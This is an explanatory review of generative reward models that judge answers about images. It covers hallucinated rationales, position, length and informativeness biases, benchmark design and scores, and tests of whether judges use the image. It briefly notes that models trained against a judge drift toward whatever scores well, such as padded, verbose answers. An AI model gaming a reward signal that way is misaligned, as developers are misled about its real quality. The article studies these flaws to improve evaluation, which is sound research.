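# Generative reward models for vision-language systems: hallucinated rationales, weak visual grounding, and position and length biases

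## What is a generative reward model, and how does it judge an answer about an image?

A generative reward model, also called a judge, is an AI model that evaluates the output of other models in words. In vision-language systems, which answer questions about images such as photographs, charts and scanned documents, the judge reads the image, the question and one or more candidate answers. It then writes a justification, called the rationale, and ends with a verdict, which is either a score or the name of the better answer. Developers use judges to compare models, select training data and reward other models during training, largely because many questions about images have answers that no simple rule can check, as when two correct descriptions of the same street scene may share few words.

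A judge that evaluates an answer in one pass, without looking at the image again or using an outside check, can generate a fluent rationale that the image contradicts. Researchers have also reported that judges favor some answers for reasons unrelated to quality, such as their length or position in the prompt.

### Vision-language models, reward models and preference pairs

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a model usually has a vision encoder that turns the image into numerical representations, a large language model that generates text, and an alignment network that connects the two. Developers first train the vision encoder on images and, separately, the language model on text. They then align the two on captioned images, and finally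 fine-tune the whole model on instructions and questions about images.

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of another model. The usual notation is r(x, y), where x is the input and y the answer; in a vision-language system, x contains both the image and the question. To train or test a reward model, developers need preference pairs, each with two answers to the same question and a label for the better one. *ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a judge that can call tools before it decides, gives an example in which the question asks what animals the four yellow patterns on a dark red box depict. One answer is fish, which is correct, and the other is crabs. Both answers give reasons based on the conventions of seafood packaging and sound informed, so the judge has to look at the image to tell which is right.

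### Scores and written judgments

The older design is the discriminative reward model, which outputs a number from a scoring layer and gives no reasons. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM-R²*, a paper on reward models for text, state the standard training loss, which derives from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here y₁ is the better answer, y₂ is the worse one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the better answer scores two points higher, σ is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, σ is about 0.12 and the loss is about 2.13. Training reduces the loss, which raises the scores of better answers relative to worse ones. The formula is the same for vision-language systems, but the input also includes the image, as *VL-GenRM* (2025)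 describes.

A generative reward model expresses its preference as text. The simplest version outputs a single label, "A" or "B", and training raises the probability of the correct label. More elaborate versions generate a rationale first. Developers can still get a numerical score from these models. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, the judge generates an explanation and then its verdict, and the reward for answer A is the log-probability of the token "A" in that verdict.

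The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) emphasizes that generative reward models are easier to interpret than discriminative ones, because people can read a written rationale instead of seeing only a score. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), reports that generative models also tend to handle unfamiliar data better, though each judgment takes more computation.

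Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that a text-only judge can reach a correct verdict without a sound justification. A rationale may cite false evidence, overlook the issue that matters, or conflict with the verdict. This limits interpretability, because a reader sees the text that preceded the verdict, which may or may not be a valid reason for it.

Judges also differ in how many answers they evaluate at once. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, while a pointwise judge scores a single answer. Ding and colleagues use both formats. In their pairwise prompt, they tell the judge that correctness matters most and ask which answer is better. In their pointwise prompt, they ask whether one response satisfies a stated constraint, true or false. The order of the answers can influence a pairwise verdict. Pointwise judging avoids this problem, but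 the judge must give comparable scores to answers that it never sees side by side.

Neither format is better on every kind of question. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared two judges on *VL-RewardBench*, a test set for vision-language judges. Both judges were built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, but one was trained in the pointwise format and the other in the pairwise format. The pointwise judge was more accurate overall, at 52.9% against 47.4%, and led by 9.1 percentage points on questions about hallucinated image content. The pairwise judge did better on reasoning questions, with 60.0% accuracy.

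### What developers use judges for

The most familiar use is evaluation, in which a judge compares two models' answers to a fixed set of questions, and each model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In data filtering, a judge rates many generated answers, and developers keep the highly rated ones as training examples. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N answers to a single question, and the system returns the one the judge prefers. Li and colleagues tried this in *VL-RewardBench* with eight answers per question, and the judges picked the winner through pairwise comparisons.

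In reinforcement learning, the judge's score becomes the training signal, so the model shifts toward whatever earns a high score. *Vero* (2026), an open recipe for training visual reasoning, prompts such a judge to compare each answer with a reference answer and to give a lower score for "gratuitous verbosity, repetition, rhetorical padding". This instruction suggests that the developers expected padded answers without it.

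*Vero* also illustrates why developers use a judge despite the trouble. It assigns different kinds of reward to different kinds of task. Replacing this mixture with one rule-based checker for mathematical answers lowered average performance from 57.2 to 51.8. The gap was largest in captioning and instruction following, where a rule has little to match against. The comparison covers the whole mixture of rewards, so it does not isolate the judge's contribution.

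*Vero* gives the judge a reference answer, which makes its task easier than it often is because it can reach a verdict by comparing two pieces of text. Best-of-N selection and most preference data normally have no reference, so the judge has to check the image to tell a true description from a false one.

### A single-pass judgment, step by step

In a single-pass judgment, the model generates its rationale and verdict in one go from its initial input, with no tool call, second look or outside check. For a pairwise judge, that input is an image, a question and two answers.

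The vision encoder first converts the image into a series of vectors. The alignment network then converts these into the format the language model uses for tokens, the small units it divides text into. The image is now part of the language model's input sequence, and any detail the encoder lost is missing from every later step. The prompt adds the instructions, the question and the two answers, one after the other.

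The model then generates the rationale one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the input and everything it has generated so far, then selects one token and appends it to the sequence. After the rationale, it generates the verdict the same way, without a separate module.

In terms of probability, the procedure looks like this, where the vertical bar means "given":

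p(rationale, verdict | image, question, answers) = p(rationale | image, question, answers) × p(verdict | rationale, image, question, answers)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the judge is accurate. Wang and colleagues use the text-only version as a training objective, with a loss that adds the log probabilities of the rationale and the verdict. The rationale's probability is itself a product, with one factor for each token.

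Nothing in this procedure checks the rationale against the image. Both terms are conditioned on the image, so it can influence every word, but the equation doesn't specify how much. A judge that generated the same rationale for every image would also satisfy it. Neither term measures truth, because a false statement about an image can be a very likely continuation of the text before it and so receive a high probability.

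The verdict also depends on the rationale, even when the rationale is inaccurate. Once the model has generated a false claim, that claim sits unmarked in the input alongside the question and the answers. The image tokens are still there too, so the model could in principle generate a verdict that contradicts its own rationale. Designers usually want the verdict to follow from the stated reasons, but when the rationale is false, this consistency leads to the wrong verdict. A false rationale also makes verdict probabilities harder to use as scores, because a high probability then rests partly on the false claim.

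Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts does not ensure that it relies on the image. Sun and colleagues show that this reward depends only on the total probability of the correct verdict, summed over all the rationales that might precede it. If two judges each choose correctly 70 times in 100, they receive the same reward even if one reads the relevant part of the image and the other repeats claims from whichever answer sounds more confident.

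Training on rationales as well requires a supply of them, and paying people to write detailed justifications is expensive. For text-only judges, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to generate a justification from a comparison and its correct label. They started from about 40,500 examples with rationales and used this model to produce rationales for another million labeled comparisons. When selecting among several attempts, they preferred justifications that were probable given the particular case but improbable on their own, which weeds out generic phrases. They also removed malformed or overlong text. A justification can still contain a false claim after passing these filters, because they only test whether it is specific and well formed.

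### A zip code on page 5

Ding and colleagues begin their paper, which appeared in December 2025 and was presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, with an example of the problem. The input is a multi-page document that includes a consumer complaint form. The question is what zip code people send the form to. Answer 1 is 89104 and Answer 2 is 89706.

The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. In its rationale, it describes a section labeled "Mail to", reproduces an address on East Sahara Avenue in Las Vegas, and says the zip code is "clearly visible" there as 89104. It chooses Answer 1. The correct zip code is 89706, in Carson City. The tool-using judge that the paper introduces retrieves five pages, finds the mailing address on page 5, and chooses Answer 2.

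Given the rationale, the equation would lead us to expect this verdict, because Answer 1 would be right if the form did show 89104. The error occurred earlier, in the rationale. The words "clearly visible" don't make the rationale more reliable, because they are ordinary phrasing for a text that justifies a reading and aren't based on any measurement of legibility.

It is harder to say where the Las Vegas address came from. The judge may have taken it from another part of the document, misread the form, or made up a plausible address around the number in Answer 1. The input format could have contributed. Ding and colleagues' benchmark supplies documents as full-page screenshots, and its prompt for tool-using judges describes a combined image with the pages arranged in rows. A zip code in such an image would occupy very few pixels. Position may also have been a factor, since the judge chose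 the first answer and the paper shows only one order. Length seems less likely, at least if the pair comes from the paper's own benchmark, where a larger model generated the wrong answers to resemble the correct ones in style and length.

A few more runs could separate some of these explanations, such as one with the answers swapped and one that asks the judge for the zip code without showing it any candidates. A rival judge's developers chose this single case to make a point, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

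### The diagnosis and its sources

Ding and colleagues generalize from cases like this one. They write that generative reward models usually work in a single pass without tools. As a result, they say, the models hallucinate rationales, show "position/length biases", and cannot retrieve or verify the content they cite. They also say that these judges systematically reward fluent answers that lack support, give too little credit to concise answers that have it, and fail on long documents and fine visual detail.

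Ding and colleagues claim both that the failures occur and that they occur because the judge works in a single pass without tools. They also blame the way developers train judges, on broad preferences rather than on gathering evidence, so by their own account the single pass is only part of the cause.

The paper cites "Li et al. 2023" for hallucinated rationales, listed in its references as *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Li and colleagues had five vision-language models describe photographs and counted the captions that mentioned objects absent from the image. When they asked for a short caption, 32.7% of the captions from LLaVA, an early open model, did so. When they asked for a brief description, the figure was 62.7%. InstructBLIP, whose captions averaged about eight words, stayed below 4% with both prompts. The researchers also asked the models yes-or-no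 questions about whether an object was present. Half of the objects were absent, yet LLaVA answered "yes" about 95% of the time in the test where the absent objects were chosen at random.

No model in that study compared two answers or justified a verdict, so the results apply to judges only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because a rationale about an image consists partly of description, and a judge is usually the same type of model as those Li and colleagues tested. But a judge also receives the candidate answers, which might give it false details or draw its attention to the right part of the image. An experiment on captions cannot show which effect is stronger, and the models tested date from 2023.

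*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al. 2024) examines length bias in a judge that compares answers but reads only text. A version of GPT-4 compared various models' responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, and the researchers used the probability that it preferred one response to the other. Length had a strong effect, with a single model's win rate ranging from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked for concise or detailed responses. The researchers report no findings of their own on position bias. They mention it only with reference to earlier work, and AlpacaEval controls for it by randomizing the order of the two responses.

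So one of the two cited studies tested vision-language models in roles other than judging, and the other tested a judge that was not a vision-language model. The statement about fluent and concise answers has no citation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about text-only judges in *Beyond Length Scaling*, arguing that the judges' rationales often focus on professional tone or formatting without verifying the underlying logic. They too offer the claim as motivation for a new method, not as a result.

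*ARM-Thinker* reports how often verdicts and answers are correct, but it does not separately measure position or length bias, or count false statements in rationales. Ding and colleagues evidently took the biases seriously, since they matched the length of answers in their benchmark and included swapped versions of the answer pairs in part of their training data. These precautions are sensible, but the size of the biases remains unknown. Direct evidence has to come from tests of vision-language models as judges, using pairs where the better answer is known and varying the image, the order of the answers and their length one at a time.

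## How often do these judges choose the wrong answer, and on what kinds of question?

Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts on preference pairs with labels that people have verified. A judge that guessed would be right on half of the pairs.

The error rate depends heavily on which pairs of answers the researchers choose. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong on about a third of the pairs in one widely used benchmark. When the same researchers drew pairs at random, Gemini models were wrong on fewer than one in twenty.

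### How researchers built the test pairs

For *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, which include photographs, charts, mathematics problems and text in images. Six vision-language models produced about 17,000 answers. Six of the paper's authors rated these answers independently, with instructions to disregard length, position and model names. The model judges had three tasks: scoring single answers from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two answers or declaring a tie, and ranking several answers at once.

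GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, came closest to the human annotators. When comparing pairs of answers, it agreed with them 77.3% of the time if ties were excluded and 63.6% if a tie was a possible verdict. Scoring single answers was harder. The average correlation with human scores was 0.49 for GPT-4V and only 0.30 for Gemini, mainly because Gemini gave most answers a score of about 4.

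*VL-RewardBench*, which Li and colleagues released in November 2024, is deliberately difficult. It has 1,250 pairs of answers, with 183 on general questions, 749 on hallucinated image content and 318 on reasoning. For the general and hallucination pairs, the researchers had four small models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) judge pairs from five existing preference datasets. Each model judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order. The researchers took each model's majority vote as its verdict and kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models misjudged.

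They then checked these pairs by hand and removed those with a wrong label, two incorrect answers, two correct answers that differed only in style, or poor images. Only 932 pairs remained, about a quarter. This heavy loss is not surprising, because four models may all disagree with a label simply because it is wrong, so this kind of filter collects labeling mistakes along with hard cases. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators' agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. That is substantial agreement, but some labels in the final set may still be disputed.

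For the reasoning pairs, Li and colleagues took questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Three commercial models wrote the answers, and the researchers paired answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. GPT-4o labeled the better answer in each pair, and people corrected its labels. The selection, which did not involve the small models, kept 318 of the 1,204 candidate pairs.

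*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers across six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. Six models wrote the long answers to general questions, and three annotators assessed each pair. For knowledge and mathematics, the researchers sampled ten answers from a single model and paired a right one with a wrong one to reduce differences in style. Subject experts then checked the reasoning in each right answer and rejected about 40% of these answers because they reached the correct conclusion through flawed steps.

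For the short questions, the researchers paired each known answer with a wrong alternative, and they kept pairs even when judges found them easy. The public version has 4,711 pairs. It omits 500 pairs on toxic content because the source data's license doesn't allow their release.

### Why accuracy can fall below 50%

Li and colleagues had each judge evaluate every pair five times in random order and took the majority verdict. They report overall accuracy, which counts every pair equally, and macro-average accuracy, the mean of the three category scores. They recommend the macro average because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark. GPT-4o scored 49.1% on general questions, 67.6% on hallucination and 70.5% on reasoning, for a macro average of 62.4%.

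In these first results, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest macro average, at 62.5%, just ahead of GPT-4o. Among the open models, Llama-3.2-90B reached 53.9%, while Qwen2-VL-72B (43.0%) and Qwen2-VL-7B (33.9%) scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The filter explains most of this. Accuracy on the general and hallucination pairs measures how a judge does on cases that four other models have already failed:

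P(judge wrong | all four wrong) = P(judge wrong and all four wrong) / P(all four wrong)

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 pairs, and the 1,000 that the small models all fail on are selected. A stronger judge fails on 500 pairs in the whole pool, so its overall accuracy is 95%. If its errors were unrelated to those of the small models, about 50 of them would fall among the selected pairs, and its accuracy there would also be about 95%. But if 400 of its errors fall there, its accuracy on the selected pairs is only 60%. The same judge can therefore score very differently on the selected pairs, depending on how much its errors overlap with those of the small models.

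Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four filters used to select the hallucination pairs, so its 19.1% accuracy on them is largely a product of that selection. Its accuracy isn't zero, presumably because the model doesn't give the same verdict every time. On the reasoning pairs, which were not selected this way, it scored 51.1%.

The filter did not directly select against GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2-VL-72B, yet they too scored only 34.5% and 32.8% on hallucination. A judge that merely found the pairs difficult would score about 50%, but these two preferred the worse answer about two times in three, so something in the pairs must have led them to choose it, as it did with the small models.

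Judges can also score below 50% without such a filter. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, the safety pairs on social bias use an image of a person and a question such as whether the person is rich or poor. The better answer is "unclear". Llama-3.2-11B chose it 20.9% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 94.5%.

Li and colleagues checked whether the filter was responsible for the difficulty by testing judges on randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks. Judges did consistently better on these than on the filtered pairs, and the Gemini models exceeded 95% accuracy. *VL-RewardBench* therefore shows where judges fail, but its scores are a poor measure of how often they fail in ordinary use.

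The 95% figure is not a good estimate of ordinary accuracy either. One of the source datasets creates its worse answers by inserting errors into accurate descriptions, which may make many pairs easy to judge. In best-of-N selection, the candidates may all be plausible and differ in one detail.

The general-correctness pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench* are probably closer to ordinary use. They contain long answers by several models, were labeled by people, and were chosen without regard to whether judges failed on them. The three strongest judges that Yasunaga and colleagues tested in December 2024 were right on only 62.6% to 63.5% of these pairs, even though the researchers had excluded comparisons on which annotators could not agree.

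### Scores since 2025

The early results are now out of date, and developers have since trained models specifically to judge. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) includes its own reward model, VL-MDR, in a comparison. The table gives a selection of the paper's *VL-RewardBench* figures, in percent; some of the older results come from the original benchmark.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
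|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 66.5 |
| UnifiedReward-Think (7B) | 77.4 | 72.5 | 65.6 | 71.8 |
| VL-MDR (7B) | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 71.8 |

VL-MDR, a discriminative model, selects the three most relevant of 21 aspects of quality, scores the answer on each and combines the scores. UnifiedReward-Think, a generative model, reached practically the same macro average but needed more than twice the computing time on the benchmark.

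Other 2026 papers report scores in a similar range. *Rationale Matters* (2026) describes a generative judge with 75.2% overall accuracy and 93.1% on the hallucination pairs. *MSRL* (2026) reports a macro average of 66.6% for a generative judge trained from the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), the open models Molmo2-4B and Molmo2-8B reach 59.6% and 68.4%.

The macro average has risen less since early 2025 than it might seem from the first results. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* already reported 70.0% for a discriminative model in January 2025. Reasoning scores have improved least, and no later model in the table matches GPT-4o's 70.5% from 2024. GPT-4o may have had an advantage there, since it wrote some of the answers and proposed the labels that people corrected.

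Small differences between these scores mean little, because with about 1,250 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, sampling error alone is roughly ±2.4 percentage points. Test conditions also affect the scores. Chen, Huang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 71.5% for UnifiedReward-Think, whereas the comparison in *Rationale Matters* implies 73.8% for the same model.

A more serious concern is that some models may have been trained on the test pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in the public version of *VL-RewardBench* overlap with RLAIF-V, a popular training dataset. Models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on the overlapping pairs, against 60% to 64% for models not trained on it. The fine-tuned models had no such lead on the remaining 921 pairs.

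The training data for VL-MDR includes RLAIF-V and three of the other datasets from which *VL-RewardBench* took its pairs. VL-MDR's developers used three large models to check the labels, but this check doesn't remove test pairs. Any overlap may have raised VL-MDR's score, so a score on the 921 clean pairs would be more convincing.

Accuracy on *Multimodal RewardBench* started higher and has changed less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro led the original results at 72.0%, with GPT-4o at 71.5%. In the comparison by Chen, Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 71.9%, VL-MDR 69.0% and UnifiedReward-Think 66.7%. Some of these figures may not be strictly comparable, because later researchers have access only to the public pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues got 72.8% when they recalculated GPT-4o's accuracy without the toxicity pairs.

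The newest commercial model in the April 2026 comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 could have considerably lower error rates, but we can't tell from these scores.

### Newer benchmarks

Several newer tests require more than a single choice between two answers. MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) counts among the three main benchmarks, has only 170 samples but uses a stricter measure alongside ordinary accuracy. A judge gets credit for a prompt only if it ranks all of that prompt's answer pairs correctly. Chen, Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4o is right on 58.2% of comparisons but gets credit for only 26.1% of prompts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures are 82.4% and 65.2%. The stricter measure matters more for a system that has to rank several candidates.

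*You Only Judge Once* reports that Molmo2-4B picks the best of four answers in 61.7% of cases on MR²Bench-Image, and Molmo2-8B in 60.0%. Guessing would score 25% here and 50% on a pairwise test, so these results are better than they look beside pairwise scores. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), VLRMBench tests judgments of individual reasoning steps and critiques of errors as well as verdicts on whole answers.

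Multimodal RewardBench 2, from December 2025, has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing mixed text and images, and reasoning. Only the reasoning task resembles judging text answers about images. Li, Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o averages 59.7% over the four tasks and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B averages 64.6% as a generative judge. These averages include generated images, so they can't be compared with the earlier scores to measure progress on text answers.

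### Is visual perception the main weakness?

Li and colleagues also tagged 895 of the general and hallucination pairs by the type of mistake the judge had to notice. In 531 pairs, the mistake concerned whether an object existed. Another 184 involved recognition, such as identifying text, a position or a face, while 69 involved visual attributes and 60 involved counting. They treated all reasoning pairs as a separate type.

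GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong on 80.9% of the recognition pairs. The average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. Li and colleagues concluded that judges fail mainly at basic visual perception and are more robust at higher-level reasoning.

The comparison does not support this conclusion, because the perception pairs were selected for the benchmark because four models failed on them, while the reasoning pairs did not have to meet this condition. Judges would therefore have high error rates on perception even if they were equally good at both tasks. The argument is almost circular for Qwen2-VL-7B, since its own failures helped determine which pairs were included. The 41.8% error rate on reasoning is also only about eight points better than guessing.

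The categories also don't separate perception from reasoning. Li and colleagues chose parts of MathVerse that rely heavily on the image, so they may count a judge's error on a geometry problem as a reasoning error when the judge misread the diagram.

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, which does not use the filter, GPT-4o was right on 87.2% of the short image questions, 72.0% of the knowledge pairs and 67.6% of the mathematics pairs. It was right on only 62.6% of the pairs with long answers to general questions, including detailed captions. The form of the answer may matter as much as whether the task tests perception, knowledge or mathematics, because a judge can check a one-word answer directly, while a long caption may contain a single false detail among many true ones. GPT-4o also had difficulty with coding (62.1%) and toxic content (58.8%).

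The older results in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* also do not show that perception is especially hard for judges. On pairs without ties, GPT-4V agreed with people 80.4% of the time on photographs from COCO, 80.1% on mathematics and 84.9% on charts, but only 64.7% on science questions.

VL-MDR's results also count against blaming perception, if that means the model never receives the visual information it needs. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 21.8% on the hallucination pairs. VL-MDR scores 75.2% after training that left the vision encoder and alignment network unchanged, though some of the gain could come from overlap between training and test data.

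Li, Fan and colleagues avoided this overlap. They kept a 2-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer to prefer captions over altered versions of them. The scoring layer reached 76.2% on the hallucination pairs, compared with 59.8% when they judged answers by the probability the same model assigned to them. The gap shows that a judge's low score can reflect how developers extract a preference from the model as well as what the vision encoder supplies. It doesn't prove that the scoring layer used the image, because the layer could in principle have learned to notice unnatural wording instead of visual errors.

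A fair comparison of perception and reasoning would need the same selection rule for both. Researchers could run the four small models on all 1,204 candidate reasoning pairs and report how often all four fail, alongside the same rate for the general and hallucination pairs before filtering. Label verifiers would also have to apply the same standard throughout, and the answers should come from the same models and have similar lengths.

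A more direct test would vary only the type of error. Suppose a chart has bars of 40 and 25 and the question asks for the difference. One wrong answer misreads the taller bar as 45 and correctly calculates 20. Another reads both bars correctly but miscalculates the difference as 20. The judge compares each wrong answer with a correct one, and because both wrong answers end in 20, the final number doesn't reveal the type of mistake. If, over many such cases, the judge chose the wrong answer more often when it contained a misreading, that would be evidence of a specific weakness in perception. The two kinds of error would also have to be equally easy for people to notice, since an obvious subtraction mistake can't be fairly compared with a barely visible difference in a bar.

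## Do the judges use the image?

A judge can choose the better of two answers without using the image, because the wording often reveals which answer people preferred. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of visual grounding, the degree to which a judgment depends on and agrees with what the image shows. To measure grounding more directly, researchers have removed, replaced or edited the image, and have trained reward models without images.

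The results vary widely between judges and between tests. Removing the image changed the accuracy of six judges by at most about four percentage points. When researchers replaced the image with a black one, Gemini-3-Pro's average score fell almost to the minimum, whereas GPT-5.1's scores fell only slightly.

### Removing the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had six vision-language models judge the same pairs of answers twice, once with the image and once with only the question and the answers. They call the difference the image reliance score:

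image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image

A judge that is right on 70% of pairs with the image and 60% without it has a reliance score of 10 percentage points. The researchers used 7,756 pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and 1,247 from *VL-RewardBench*, after correcting labels they considered wrong. In one pair, the annotators had preferred an answer that described a single track in the snow, although the photograph shows several. The table gives accuracy in percent and reliance in percentage points.

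| Judge | *MLLM-as-a-Judge*: without image | With | Reliance | *VL-RewardBench*: without image | With | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
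| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

A low reliance score can mean either that a judge barely uses the image or that the pairs don't require it. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images". But if the worse answer in every pair contradicted itself, even a judge with perfect vision would have a reliance score of zero, because it would be right every time with or without the image.

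*MLLM-as-a-Judge* does contain a strong textual clue to the better answer. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the answers without the image and found that the better answer was less detailed in only 32% of pairs. Always choosing the more detailed answer would therefore be right 68% of the time, slightly better than any judge in the table.

This clue explains how a judge can do well without the image, but not why adding the image helps so little. GPT-4o was wrong on 34.5% of the pairs without the image, and adding it improved accuracy by only one point. Some of the remaining errors may concern style or reasoning, which the image can't settle, or details too fine for the model to make out. But if many of them concerned things the model could see, a judge that used the image well should have corrected more.

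The reliance score is also a net figure. If the image corrects 10% of a judge's verdicts and spoils 9%, the score is only one point. Zou and colleagues found that reliance was consistently higher on pairs where the less detailed answer was correct. They take this as a sign that the image matters most when the judge has to check correctness and can't rely on detail. They call the preference for more detailed answers informativeness bias. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 85.3% of pairs where the more detailed answer was better and on 26.3% of the others. Removing the image widened such gaps by up to 18.6 points, depending on the judge and benchmark.

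These findings suggest that the image has a larger effect than the overall score implies. If a judge had an overall reliance of 1 point on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and its gap widened by the full 18.6 points, the image would raise its accuracy by 13.6 points on the 32% of pairs where the less detailed answer is better and lower it by about 5 points on the rest. We can't tell whether any single judge fits both numbers, but the image would considerably affect the verdicts of one that did.

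*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how agreement with human annotators can hide an image's effect, although the task was to label text. Thirteen vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, decided whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was figurative or literal in a given sentence, and were told to ignore any accompanying image. Adding an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. But these changes largely cancelled out, so agreement was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one.

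When a model gave different labels with the two images, the label moved toward the meaning shown in only 37% of cases, so a changed label was not evidence that the model had used what the image showed. A useful test of grounding has to check whether the judgment changes in the right direction.

Sampling error is a smaller concern, but it matters when comparing judges. On *VL-RewardBench*, GPT-4o's 3.20 points amount to about 40 pairs. If adding the image changed a fifth of its verdicts, the margin of error would be roughly ±2.5 points, so the differences between judges in that column mean little.

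### Replacing the image

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) avoids part of the problem with accuracy by comparing a judge's scores for the same response before and after a change to the input. It tests 26 models on a benchmark of 1,804 samples from 29 existing datasets. The judging is pointwise, with scores from 1 to 10.

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote three candidate questions for each image, with instructions to make each one require both the image and the text. Twelve people then chose the best question and rejected it if it could be answered without the image. Three models of varying strength wrote the responses, so that the judges would score both good and bad ones.

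The researchers altered these inputs in nine ways, with about 200 samples for each. Five of the changes should lower the score: a black image, an empty question, both at once, a question from another sample, and an image from another sample. To measure the response to these changes, Lee and colleagues define Bias-Deviation, where y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change:

Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), over samples with y > 1

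The denominator is the largest possible decrease. A fall from 9 to 8 gives a value of 1/8, or 0.125, and a fall from 9 to 1 or from 2 to 1 gives 1. If the score rises or stays the same, the value is 0. For these five changes, a higher value is better.

The other four changes should leave the score alone. They add a caption to the question, attach an irrelevant image to a text-only question, alter the look of the image, or print words on it. Here the researchers use Bias-Conformity:

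Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

A change from 9 to 8 gives 0.875, and an unchanged score gives 1. Both measures are needed because a judge that gave every response a 7 would have perfect Bias-Conformity but a Bias-Deviation of zero. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained for judging, comes closer to this than most judges. It scored at least 0.926 on all four harmless changes but only 0.147 with a black image.

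The table shows Bias-Deviation for some of the judges. All but the last two models used a reasoning mode, and the average covers every configuration tested.

| Judge | Black image | Mismatched image | Mismatched question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
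| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.989 |
| Average | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

Gemini-3-Pro's result with a black image corresponds to a drop of about 7.3 points for a response that originally scored 9, and GPT-5.1's to a drop of about 1.5. GPT-5.1 did hardly any better, at 0.200, when the question was also missing and it had nothing to compare the response to.

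GPT-5.1's Bias-Conformity was 0.867 when the researchers altered only the look of the image, which means its scores moved by about 13% of the maximum. That is nearly as much as they moved when the whole image was removed. The comparison is rough because Bias-Conformity counts increases as well as decreases and the samples differ. The edits were also supposed to be harmless, but some, such as mirroring an image that contains text, may not be.

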